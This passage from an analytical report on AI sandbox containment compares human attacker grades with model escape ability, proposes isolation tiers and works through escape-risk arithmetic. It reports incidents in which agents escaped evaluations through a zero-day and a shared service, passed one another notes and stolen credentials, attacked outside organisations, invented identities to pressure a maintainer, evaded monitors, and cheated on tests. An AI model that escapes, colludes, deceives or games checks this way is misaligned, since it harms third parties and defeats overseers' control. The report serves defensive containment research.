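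| The rules exclude routes that the model could use | Too high |
| Testers have source code or credentials that the model lacks | Too low |
| Testers use AI and nobody records it, so an escape counts as the work of unaided people | Too low |
| Security staff know about the test | Too high if they watch more closely than usual, too low if they let suspicious actions pass |
| The test copy differs from the live system | Too high if the copy is newer or has fewer exceptions, too low if it lacks the live system's monitoring |

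The errors that make a sandbox look too strong, such as restricted access, short trials and flat fees, also save money, so a laboratory with a limited budget will tend to make several of them at once. Giving testers the source code, as RAND recommends, errs on the safe side if the model doesn't have it, and can partly make up for a short trial.

Differences between the test copy and the live system are harder to deal with because they grow over time. An engineer can open a connection to fix an urgent problem and forget to close it, or someone can postpone an update. At SL3, RAND recommends that security teams keep a read-only reference copy of the relevant software and frequently compare running systems with it. Whether a mismatch comes from a breach or an ordinary mistake, the trial's result may no longer apply to the sandbox the model is in.

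## Where the comparison with humans fails

Even with good grades for both its model and its sandbox, a laboratory still has to assume the model would attack much as the human testers did. Most of the evidence from 2026 is against that assumption.

### Strong and weak in unexpected places

A person who can develop exploits can normally also open an email account. A model's skill at one task is a less reliable guide to its skill at another. ARTEMIS got into a server that ten professionals had failed to break into, then struggled with an ordinary graphical page. In a hacking exercise that someone had connected to the real internet by mistake, Claude Mythos 5 got malicious software onto 15 real systems and broke into a security company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the model had earlier tried several ways of getting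 a phone number for an email account and failed at all of them.

Mythos 5's judgement was also uneven. It took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that someone had staged the environment. Anthropic reported in a later assessment that another model of about the same ability spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. A human professional would be very unlikely to make either mistake. If a laboratory had graded these models as "competent professionals", the grade would not have predicted these mistakes or how long the models kept going.

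A profile that records each skill separately helps here, as long as the laboratory compares each barrier with the skill that could defeat it. For example, a model that has trouble with phone numbers may still be able to escape a hypervisor. There is still little evidence about barriers that depend on people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, an agent there invented several identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, but one failure isn't enough to estimate how often such attempts would work. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, so a laboratory shouldn't assume that a model will stick to technical attacks.

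Models also know about an unusually wide range of published flaws. A human specialist knows some products well and looks up the rest, while a model has probably read about thousands of flaws in training. For example, GPT-5.6-Cyber's second escape in the Trail of Bits test relied on two flaws that developers had already fixed. A human expert could have used the same two, but would first have had to find them among the developers' other changes.

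Fast patching removes much of the advantage a model gets from knowing many published flaws, because those flaws are useful only until the operators install the fixes. In a human trial, the laboratory can also give testers a searchable archive of known flaws in every component, and enough time to go through it. Private test tasks stop a model from reciting a memorised solution, but they don't take away its general knowledge.

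That knowledge extends beyond flaws. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because they worked out that it might host solutions to their test tasks. In an AISI exercise, a sandboxed agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Outside testers would need a good briefing to start with as much knowledge.

### Attempts that are cheap and connected

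A human trial might include a dozen attempts. When Anthropic looked for cyber evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, it found 141,006 to review. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The runs took place in many different environments, so this isn't the escape rate of any particular sandbox. But no human trial of a realistic size would reveal an event that rare, and small chances add up over so many runs.

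In August, Anthropic found a seventh run, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that its first search had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, whereas the professionals in the Stanford study had at most 10 hours.

The simplest calculations treat attempts as independent, but the attempts at OpenAI were not. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents working on separate tasks began leaving one another notes in May 2026 through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI had given them all the same credential, so they could do this without exploiting a flaw. Agents later used the notes to pass on stolen credentials and working attacks, which others reused in separate evaluations. OpenAI also disclosed that, in AISI's incident, GPT-5.6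 Sol reused a credential that another company's model had left in public. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its own evaluation incidents.

A thousand AI runs that share notes resemble one large team working for months more than a thousand professionals working alone. RAND would rate such a team OC3 or higher, even if each run on its own looked like OC2, so grading runs one at a time misses part of the threat.

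Separating the runs is probably easier than finding a human team that resembles them. Operators can give each run its own credentials and erase anything it writes before the next one starts. The separation needs testing as well. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work and restricted the service on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents had found a different way to leave notes in it. A simple test would be to put two human testers in separate sandboxes and ask them to get a message to each other.

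### Skill that varies with the budget

A model's measured skill depends on how much computation the evaluator allows, whereas a human professional's skill stays about the same from day to day. AISI found that raising the usual caps on computation changes even how fast the best models appear to be improving. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents "spent a substantial amount of inference compute" to reach the internet. A test with a tight token budget might have underestimated the skill the same models showed in July.

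Tools have a similar effect, as GPT-5's results with different scaffolds showed in the Stanford study. If a model can install software in its sandbox, it can also choose some of its own tools, so the evaluator's list of tools may be incomplete.

The laboratory should report each grade with the budget and tools used to produce it. It can test the model at several budgets to see whether results still improve as the budget grows, and should base the grade on the largest budget the model could have inside the company. If that budget is too expensive to test, the laboratory has to extrapolate and leave a wider margin between model and sandbox.

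### Stealth, and whether anyone responds

Many hacking tests have no active defenders, so a person and a model can both retrieve the flag even if only the person could have done so without being detected. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) judges that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers, since recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. If so, a well-monitored sandbox may be safer against a model than against a human attacker with the same technical skill.

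This advantage is probably shrinking. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In one experiment, models tried to leave simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it actually made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex operations.

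The 45% leaves out the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which were 64% of the total. Its share of undetected escapes across all runs was therefore about

0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16%.

The lower figure describes what the model did in the experiment. A containment argument that assumes a determined attacker should use the higher one.

Newer models may also write down less of their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could do this only for problems of about six minutes. A model can mislead a monitor even without hiding anything. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on its own incidents, the ones that read reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated statements that its environment was simulated led the monitor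 to treat it as simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen did catch such behaviour reliably. Human attackers don't write out their reasoning as they work, so a trial with humans can't test whether a monitor would be misled in this way.

An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, nearly two weeks before the agents broke out to attack Hugging Face, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. Rein cites another OpenAI case in which a monitor issued an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, yet the run continued for another two and a half hours.

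A laboratory can measure how quickly it detects and stops an attack by running its human trial with the usual monitors on and the usual staff on call, and timing both the first alert and the shutdown. If the shutdown comes two and a half hours after the alert, the remaining barriers have to hold for at least that long. Rein also recommends treating the systems that record a model's actions as security-critical, since an attacker who can alter the logs can make every later measurement useless.

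### Models that suspect a test

Human testers know they are in a test, but they are paid to succeed. A model may have no such incentive, and it often suspects a test even when nobody has mentioned one. In the same study, AISI found that the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, not how capable it is.) Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor.

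A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and neither has to change what it does. Anthropic tries to measure the effect more directly by having an investigator examine the model's internal state and a judge score whether awareness of a test shaped a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

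This is a serious gap, and comparing runs with and without suspicion won't easily fill it. If the model voices suspicion in 96% of runs, a test of 500 runs would include only about 20 in which it doesn't. Even if it behaved well in all 20, its true rate of bad behaviour in such runs could still be as high as 14%. The model might also have been suspicious in some of those 20 without writing it down.

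A model that suspects it is being tested could look safer than it is, because it behaves well when it thinks someone is watching, or more dangerous, because it attacks systems it takes to be imaginary. Anthropic at first explained its own incidents mostly by the second effect, saying that Claude had attacked real companies because it believed they were part of the exercise. It later concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief. In one experiment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mentioned possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

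*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI incident and found much the same. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though less markedly. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. Evaluators should treat attempted escapes the same way.

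The main danger in grading a model's skill is that the model holds back and gets too low a grade. The 96% figure comes from an alignment test, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 holds back in tests of hacking skill. But a model can score below its ability without a hidden motive, as GPT-5.2's early exits on SandboxEscapeBench show. Evaluators can read the transcripts of failed runs, try again with hints, or use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual safety training. These methods help with refusals and lack of effort, but they are less certain to work on a model that deliberately hides what it can do.

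### Cheating in cyber tests

Scores can also be too high. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes attempted to cheat in its cyber evaluations. AISI counts it as cheating if a model takes a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules, whether or not the model means to deceive. Nobody had prompted the models to do this. The Decoder lists the rates from AISI's charts:

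| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

An automated monitor counted the cases and may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. AISI saw no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks a model's training has a large influence on how often it cheats.

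A model that finds a solution online may get credit for an exploit that would take a person three hours. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing and knows of no successful cheating in its published results, but cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Asking models about cheating is not much help. When AISI did so, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't mentioned it in their reasoning.

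A containment team needs to know about some of this cheating, including attacks on machines other than the target, such as the one the model is running on. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. An evaluator who throws out such a run because the model cheated loses some of the best available evidence about escape. It would be better to remove the run from the hacking score and record it as an attack on the sandbox.

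### Inclination in a weakened sandbox

Anthropic has also tested its newest models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

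Leaving was easy, so these results are evidence of how inclined the models were to leave, not of how well they can escape. Mythos 5.2 seems less inclined to leave than Mythos 5 was, but in AISI's monitoring experiment it was about three times as likely as earlier models to escape unnoticed once it tried. A laboratory that chose a weaker sandbox because of the 3.1% would be confusing inclination with ability.

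Inclination also depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic built a CTF task, modelled on its incidents, whose only solution was out of bounds. In this task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, twice its rate in the weakened sandbox. For Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the figure was about 30%. A rate of 3.1% in one set of scenarios therefore doesn't mean the rate will be low in a task that can't be solved within bounds.

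### The containment failures of 2026

If comparing grades is a good way to choose isolation, containment should fail mainly where a model's skill exceeds the strength of its sandbox. The failures that companies and AISI disclosed in 2026 are a small but useful test of this. They involved three sets of test environments:

| Test environment | Models | How they reached the internet | Who else could have done it |
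|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal evaluations | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Through an unknown flaw in a permitted service | A skilled professional or team |
| Irregular's evaluations | Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta | Through a connection left open by mistake | Anyone |
| AISI's simulated networks | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Through access that AISI had given them | Anyone |

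Skill did decide whether OpenAI's agents got out in July. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw (a zero-day) in the package service. An amateur would probably have failed, since RAND's experts gave amateurs the lowest score for finding and exploiting a zero-day.

But OpenAI also made things easier for the agents. They had already reached the internet through the same service by 26 May, and an internal OpenAI team noticed disallowed access around then. In late June the agents took administrator control of the service. They used it so heavily that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect the suspicious internal activity that led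 it to discover the breach until 19 July. Once outside, the agents relied partly on credentials that users had exposed publicly, but also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's own systems.

A comparison of grades would have been useful here if it had covered the package service, the shared credential and the people responding to alerts, as well as the virtual machines.

At Irregular, the models needed no skill to reach the internet because the connection was open. Claude then broke into real organisations with basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. OpenAI says one of its models there also appeared to exploit a basic flaw in a real website. According to a statement quoted by CTV News, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also got online because of an error by Irregular and exploited a flaw in another company's service. Channelwise reports that Irregular called the Meta case a basic configuration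 error.

Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Skill affected how much damage the models could do once they were online, but a far weaker attacker could also have got online. Any grade for Irregular's intended design would not have applied to the sandbox in use.

In the AISI case (INC-2026-07-28-01), no agent tried to escape the sandbox. AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in total, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm. Its monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

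According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), 17 of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain its lower rate. A difference in inclination is more plausible, although the runs were not independent, since later agents found and used things that earlier ones had left online.

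AISI allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, so the wish to match human conditions helped cause the incident. A professional tester who attacks outsiders risks their career and prosecution, and normally won't do it. The models had no comparable deterrent, and AISI hadn't told them what they were allowed to do on the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough.

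Attacker skill decided whether the models got out in only one of the three environments, because the other two had no barrier for an attacker to defeat. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, called OpenAI's case "more of a containment story than an attacker story", but that description fits Irregular's case better. Three environments are too few to estimate how common each kind of failure is.

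### Would human testers have found the errors?

A supporter of human testing can reply that an open internet connection is part of the setup, so a trial of the real configuration would have found it. In Irregular's case, this is almost certainly true. A tester who was told there was no internet access would have checked and discovered the connection within minutes, and the trial would have correctly shown that the setup could not contain attackers of any skill level.

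Finding the error did not require a skilled attacker, however. Anthropic says that careful validation of every internet path before the evaluations would have helped reveal the problem sooner. An automatic check can test those paths at the start of every run with almost no effort, while human testers can examine only a few environments. If one environment in fifty had an open connection, testers who tried ten at random would miss it about four times in five. A human trial would also have had to take place while the connection was open. Anthropic's earliest incident was in January, and nobody noticed the misconfiguration until July.

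Human testers could have done more at OpenAI. A good team with a few weeks, the package service's documentation and the same access to the service as the agents might well have found one of the flaws. It would also have set off alerts, and OpenAI could have learned in a drill that its staff might let a suspicious run continue. But fixing what the team found might not have been enough. OpenAI blocked the known routes on 5 and 6 July, and the agents were back on the internet on 8 July. Testers would have had to test again after each fix and keep looking after they found the first flaw.

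At AISI, human testers would have reported that the internet was open, which AISI already knew. They would not have harassed a software maintainer, as the models did, so the trial would have given no warning of that behaviour. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun adding monitoring that can block actions during a run. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm from models "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

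Models can do some of the checking. AISI has used frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations, which is easier to repeat after each change than a human trial. It published an account of that exercise on 7 July, three weeks before it discovered its own incident. The open connection in that incident was a deliberate setting, so even a perfect search for mistakes could have failed to flag it.

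## Setting tiers of required isolation

Isolation tiers let a company agree in advance on how strong a model's sandbox must be. Each tier is a set of isolation measures that the company requires for models at or above a given level of attack skill. Without an agreed standard, a company can grade its model and test its sandbox but still be unable to settle whether the sandbox is strong enough. Companies already tie security measures to what a model can do, but mostly to stop people from stealing the model.

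### Company frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve AI companies. Nine set capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra precautions. Eleven commit the company to securing its model weights against theft.

Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is the most explicit about this, recommending a security level for models that reach certain thresholds. The levels follow the goals of RAND's levels but not their specific measures. The part closest to containment is the approach to misaligned models, which Google describes as exploratory and for which it sets no criteria for acceptable risk. The framework's "alert thresholds" would transfer well to containment. Google sets them below the real thresholds so that a test should give warning before a model crosses a real one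 between two assessments.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a company-defined set of safeguards, ASL-3, once a model passed a capability threshold, and a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model didn't need stronger ones. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that Anthropic found capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected, and that the new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency but notes that the policy still relies largely on self-reporting. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026, according to Anthropic.

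OpenAI has come closest to setting tiers for containment. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model, for hacking, as one that can develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal.

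The Critical threshold is too high to trigger strict containment. RAND considers having zero-days available at scale much more feasible for OC4 than for OC3, so a Critical model is roughly at OC4 in that respect. A model needs far less capability to escape from one sandbox. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, pointed out that the 2025 version did not yet specify what the company would do about a Critical model. OpenAI had to work this out quickly in August 2026, when it decided it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It then required its strictest isolation for Astra, cyber models and all other cyber-related work, so a weaker model also gets the strictest sandbox if its task is hacking. *OpenAI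 pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the first round of upgrades proved insufficient and that OpenAI paused training again in September. In October it ended internet access for frontier models in training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

### From keeping thieves out to keeping a model in

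Reusing RAND's security levels for containment would be convenient because Google has already adopted them, and many of the measures carry over. Timely patching, minimal privileges, configuration checks and protection against zero-days all make it harder for an AI to get out as well as for attackers to get in.

Other defenses against human attackers lose most of their value against a confined model. Guards and staff screening protect against abilities that the model mostly lacks. Encrypting stored weights stops a thief from using a stolen copy, but it does not restrain a model that is already running. A cap on outgoing data works well against theft because weights are large. At one megabyte per second, copying one terabyte of weights takes more than eleven days, but sending a 100-kilobyte attack program takes only a tenth of a second.

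Containment also needs measures that a plan against theft might leave out. Each run needs its own credentials and storage, or the model in one run can help the model in another. Every service the model is allowed to use is part of the boundary. Someone must be able to stop the model quickly and limit how often it can try again. A laboratory could therefore keep RAND's attacker grades and write a new list of measures for each tier.

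RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) shows what the top of such a list might look like. It proposes buildings that can run trained models at SL5, with data diodes (devices that let data pass in only one direction) and strict partitions between systems. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would be much better suited to a finished model that answers questions than to a model in training that has to install new software every day.

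### Rating the host, the network and the tools separately

Two British schemes deal with the sandbox itself. Inspect is AISI's open-source software for running evaluations, and its sandboxing toolkit comes with a protocol that AISI divides into three axes:

- Tooling: which tools the model can use, and whether it can run code at all.
- Host: what stops the model from escaping to the machine it runs on, or damaging it.
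- Network: which outside systems the model can reach.

The toolkit isolates only what developers send to the sandbox. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that a model's tool calls run in the evaluation's main process, while work such as shell commands often needs a separate environment. If a developer forgets this when writing a new tool, part of the model's work may run outside the sandbox.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance on AI agents in August 2026. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the guidance sets out four levels of network isolation, from unrestricted access to no external access with a locally hosted model. The strictest level requires a local model because an agent needs a connection to use a model hosted elsewhere. A similar scale for computing runs from no isolation to dedicated hardware. The NCSC's minimum of a hypervisor, mentioned earlier,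 falls somewhere in the middle of that scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that organisations should, where possible, run the model on separate machines from those that carry out the agent's commands.

OpenAI's July failure shows why separate scales are a good idea. Before the failure, OpenAI varied network and tool access by workload, so some runs had no internet or tools while others could fetch packages. Isolation failed at the package service, not the virtual machines, so an accurate rating of the virtual machines alone would not have revealed the weakness.

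### A rule for choosing a tier

A rule that takes these problems into account could have five steps:

1. Grade the model skill by skill, with the best tools and the largest token budget it could have in use.
2. Raise the grade to allow for ability that the tests missed and for growth before the next test.
3. List every route out of the sandbox, including permitted services and other runs, and find the weakest.
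4. Decide what chance of escape is tolerable, given the harm an escape could do, and spread it over the planned number of attempts.
5. Choose the lowest tier in which even the weakest route withstands attackers above the raised grade, at the tolerated chance per attempt.

The second step is easiest to calculate for time. Suppose a model's horizon is 10 hours on a modest token budget. In the Lyptus study, a larger budget and a second attempt raised one model's horizon by a factor of about 3.4. If the next grading is six months away and horizons double every 4.7 months, growth adds a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or 2.4. The laboratory should then plan for

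10 × 3.4 × 2.4 ≈ 82 hours,

which is about two working weeks. The growth factor applies to a model still in training, or to a series of models that share a sandbox. A finished model improves more slowly, through better tools and larger budgets.

A margin of about eight times in human hours can span different numbers of attacker grades, depending on the starting time. Under Common Criteria, going from one day to eight adds 2 points for time, while going from three weeks to nearly six months adds 13, more than enough to move an attack up two bands. Working out the margin for each factor and then looking up the grade is therefore safer.

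For the fourth step, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) suggests dividing risks by both likelihood and severity, as engineers do in aviation and nuclear power. In its example, an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable. A laboratory could tolerate a higher chance of escape from a sandbox surrounded by dummy data than from one next to its production passwords. If it tolerates a 5% chance of at least one escape in 300 independent attempts, the chance per attempt has to be below about one in 5,800.

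The table below is only an illustration. The order of the tiers is fairly conventional, but nobody has tested whether the grades match them.

| Tier | Where the model's code runs | Network | Highest raised grade | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fully patched container | A short list of permitted sites | Below OC1 | One flaw in the shared kernel |
| 2 | Container inside a virtual machine | A few services, through a proxy | OC1 | A flaw in the hypervisor or a permitted service |
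| 3 | Tier 2 on a dedicated host | The same services, with separate credentials for each run | OC2 | A zero-day in a permitted service |
| 4 | Tier 3 on machines with no route to the internet or the company's network | None; staff load software beforehand | OC3 | Shared internal services and configuration mistakes |
| 5 | Physically separate site | One-way hardware links | OC4, for technical skills only | People, and what they do with the model's output |

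The strongest models of late 2026 have at least OC2 skill even before any margin is added, so they belong in tier 4 or 5 of this table. OpenAI's setup in July was closest to tier 2. Its offline training environments are roughly tier 4.

The tooling axis can override the table, because a model that can't run code or use tools has little to attack with, however skilled it is. One advocate of stronger sandboxes, quoted by the open-source infrastructure site Superuser, says agents that only summarise text may be fine in ordinary containers.

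### Twelve professionals and 300 attempts

For example, a developer might want to let a model make 300 unattended attempts at hacking tasks. The model performs at the level of a competent professional in tests, and the developer treats each attempt as a possible attempt to escape. Twelve professionals have each attacked the sandbox for two weeks, and none got out.

The trial isn't enough, even before considering the number of attempts, because the testers were of the same grade as the model and so it provides no evidence of a margin. The model's grade is also probably a lower bound on its skill.

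The risk of escape grows with repeated attempts. Twelve failures are compatible with a chance of escape as high as 22% per attempt, and at that rate an escape becomes more likely than not by the third attempt. This figure may be too pessimistic, because many sandboxes probably have no flaw that a professional could find.

Suppose instead that one sandbox in five has such a flaw, and that a professional or the model would exploit it in 5% of attempts. By the reasoning in the earlier example of a flawed sandbox, the twelve failures leave about a 12% chance of an escape in 300 attempts. A developer that tolerates at most a 5% chance would still have to change something.

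The next table compares the options under these assumptions and for a flaw that is harder to exploit, where each attempt succeeds only 1% of the time. The extra barrier is untested and has its own one-in-five chance of a flaw.

| Option | Chance of escape, easier flaw (5% per attempt) | Chance of escape, harder flaw (1% per attempt) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 testers, 300 attempts | 12% | 17% |
| 31 testers, 300 attempts | 5% | 15% |
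| 12 testers, 10 attempts | 5% | 2% |
| 12 testers, 300 attempts, extra independent barrier | At most 2% | At most 4% |

More testing helps much only if the flaw is fairly easy to find. With the harder flaw, 19 more testers reduce the risk by two or three percentage points. The professionals in Lin and colleagues' study earned $200 an hour if they worked all ten hours. At that rate, hiring the 19 testers for two weeks would cost about $300,000.

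Fewer attempts help in both cases, but limiting the model to 10 instead of 300 may defeat the purpose of running it. The developer could plan for 300 and stop the run at the first sign of an attack. If monitors notice one attempt in ten and staff always shut the run down for good, the model gets ten attempts on average. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Deciding to give that instruction takes longer. Under the process OpenAI described in August, an alert could take 30 minutes to arrive, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the run.

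A higher tier gives the best result for the easier flaw and does nearly as well as a strict limit for the harder one, but only if the barriers are independent. If the same administrator password opens both, or both use the same vulnerable software, the second adds little. OpenAI says it has designed its new network controls so that one compromise alone does not give access to the internet. For the developer in this example, an extra barrier plus an automatic stop is probably a better use of money than more testers.

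### Three approaches

Human-anchored tiers are attractive mainly because a laboratory can set them in advance. Secure buildings and dedicated hardware take months or years to prepare, so the laboratory has to decide what to build before the model exists. Attacker grades connect that decision to decades of experience with human intruders and let outsiders compare companies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, calls for measurable risk tiers defined at least partly by capabilities, including one tier that the model has not reached. A company that followed the same principle for isolation would always have a stronger sandbox planned than the one in use. Among the companies, Google most clearly supports using RAND's levels, but it does so to protect against theft. No company has published a full set of human-anchored containment tiers.

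OpenAI has instead let the model attack the exact setup, which avoids having to translate between human and machine skill. The attacker has the model's own strengths and gaps, can make thousands of attempts, and can start again after every change to the software. OpenAI found escapes, routes to the internet, and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate. Human testers who each work alone on one sandbox might easily miss the communication between tasks. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. If it is right, human trials will eventually be slower and more expensive than tests by models, and give worse results.

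Strong isolation by default doesn't depend on measuring a model's capabilities accurately. Capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and they can miss an uneven profile, as Caputo and colleagues point out. A laboratory that always assumes a strong attacker won't put an underrated model in a weak sandbox. For networks, the NCSC similarly advises organisations to deny access by default and permit only the connections a task needs. Xu Wang co-founded the Kata Containers project, which runs containers inside small virtual machines. Wang argues in Superuser that nobody can vouch for code that a model writes, so it belongs in a harder sandbox, like a stranger's code on a public cloud.

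One version of this approach varies isolation by possible harm. The NCSC recommends robust sandboxes for higher-risk deployments, and OpenAI has a similar rule for all cyber-related work. Caputo and colleagues favour tiers based on expected harm, estimating likelihood and severity where possible. Their tiers would account for skill, because the likelihood of harm depends on it, as well as the model's surroundings and users.

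### What the disagreement depends on

The case for human-anchored tiers depends on human grades predicting escape reasonably well. In SandboxEscapeBench, these grades separated the easiest tasks from the rest but did little more, and skill decided the outcome in only one of the three test environments that failed in 2026. However, anyone who rejects human grades still needs some reason to think that next year's model will require a stronger sandbox than this year's, and a list of the current model's escapes doesn't provide a forecast.

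Too much isolation wastes time and money. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from its new controls, including a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. Many Astra workloads stayed on hold until OpenAI could move them, although it gave safety research priority. Monitoring, a separate expense, used about 20% as much computation as the work it covered. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent describes a trade-off between security, performance and operational complexity. Staff may also ask for exceptions if isolation is too inconvenient, and each exception is a possible route out.

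In the example above, an extra barrier cuts the chance of an escape from 12% to about 2%, so it is worth paying up to about a tenth of what an escape would cost. That may be almost nothing for a text-processing job with nothing valuable nearby, but it could easily exceed the price of a barrier for a model that can break into other companies. The argument for strong defaults therefore depends largely on how bad an escape would be, and companies have an incentive to underestimate harm to other people.

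There probably aren't enough testers, either. At two weeks each, the roughly 17,500 clean trials calculated earlier for 300 attempts would take one expert about 700 years. Even a trial with a dozen people would strain the supply of testers if every laboratory repeated it after each major update. Laboratories could share results for common software, and OpenAI has said it will convene AI institutes, evaluators and other laboratories to improve shared practices for high-risk evaluations. But they can't share results for the local services and settings that caused most of the trouble in 2026.

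A laboratory could combine these approaches. It could use human grades to decide what to build, set a high minimum for any model that runs its own code, and only then let models attack the finished setup.

### When the model is better than the available testers

A model may eventually be a more skilled attacker than any person a laboratory can hire. One response is to use teams as anchors. RAND's OC3 already includes a team, so the human scale can extend well above individuals. However, each team counts as only one trial. Twelve unsuccessful teams of ten give the same 22% upper bound on the success rate as twelve unsuccessful individuals and require ten times the labour, although the bound applies to a stronger attacker.

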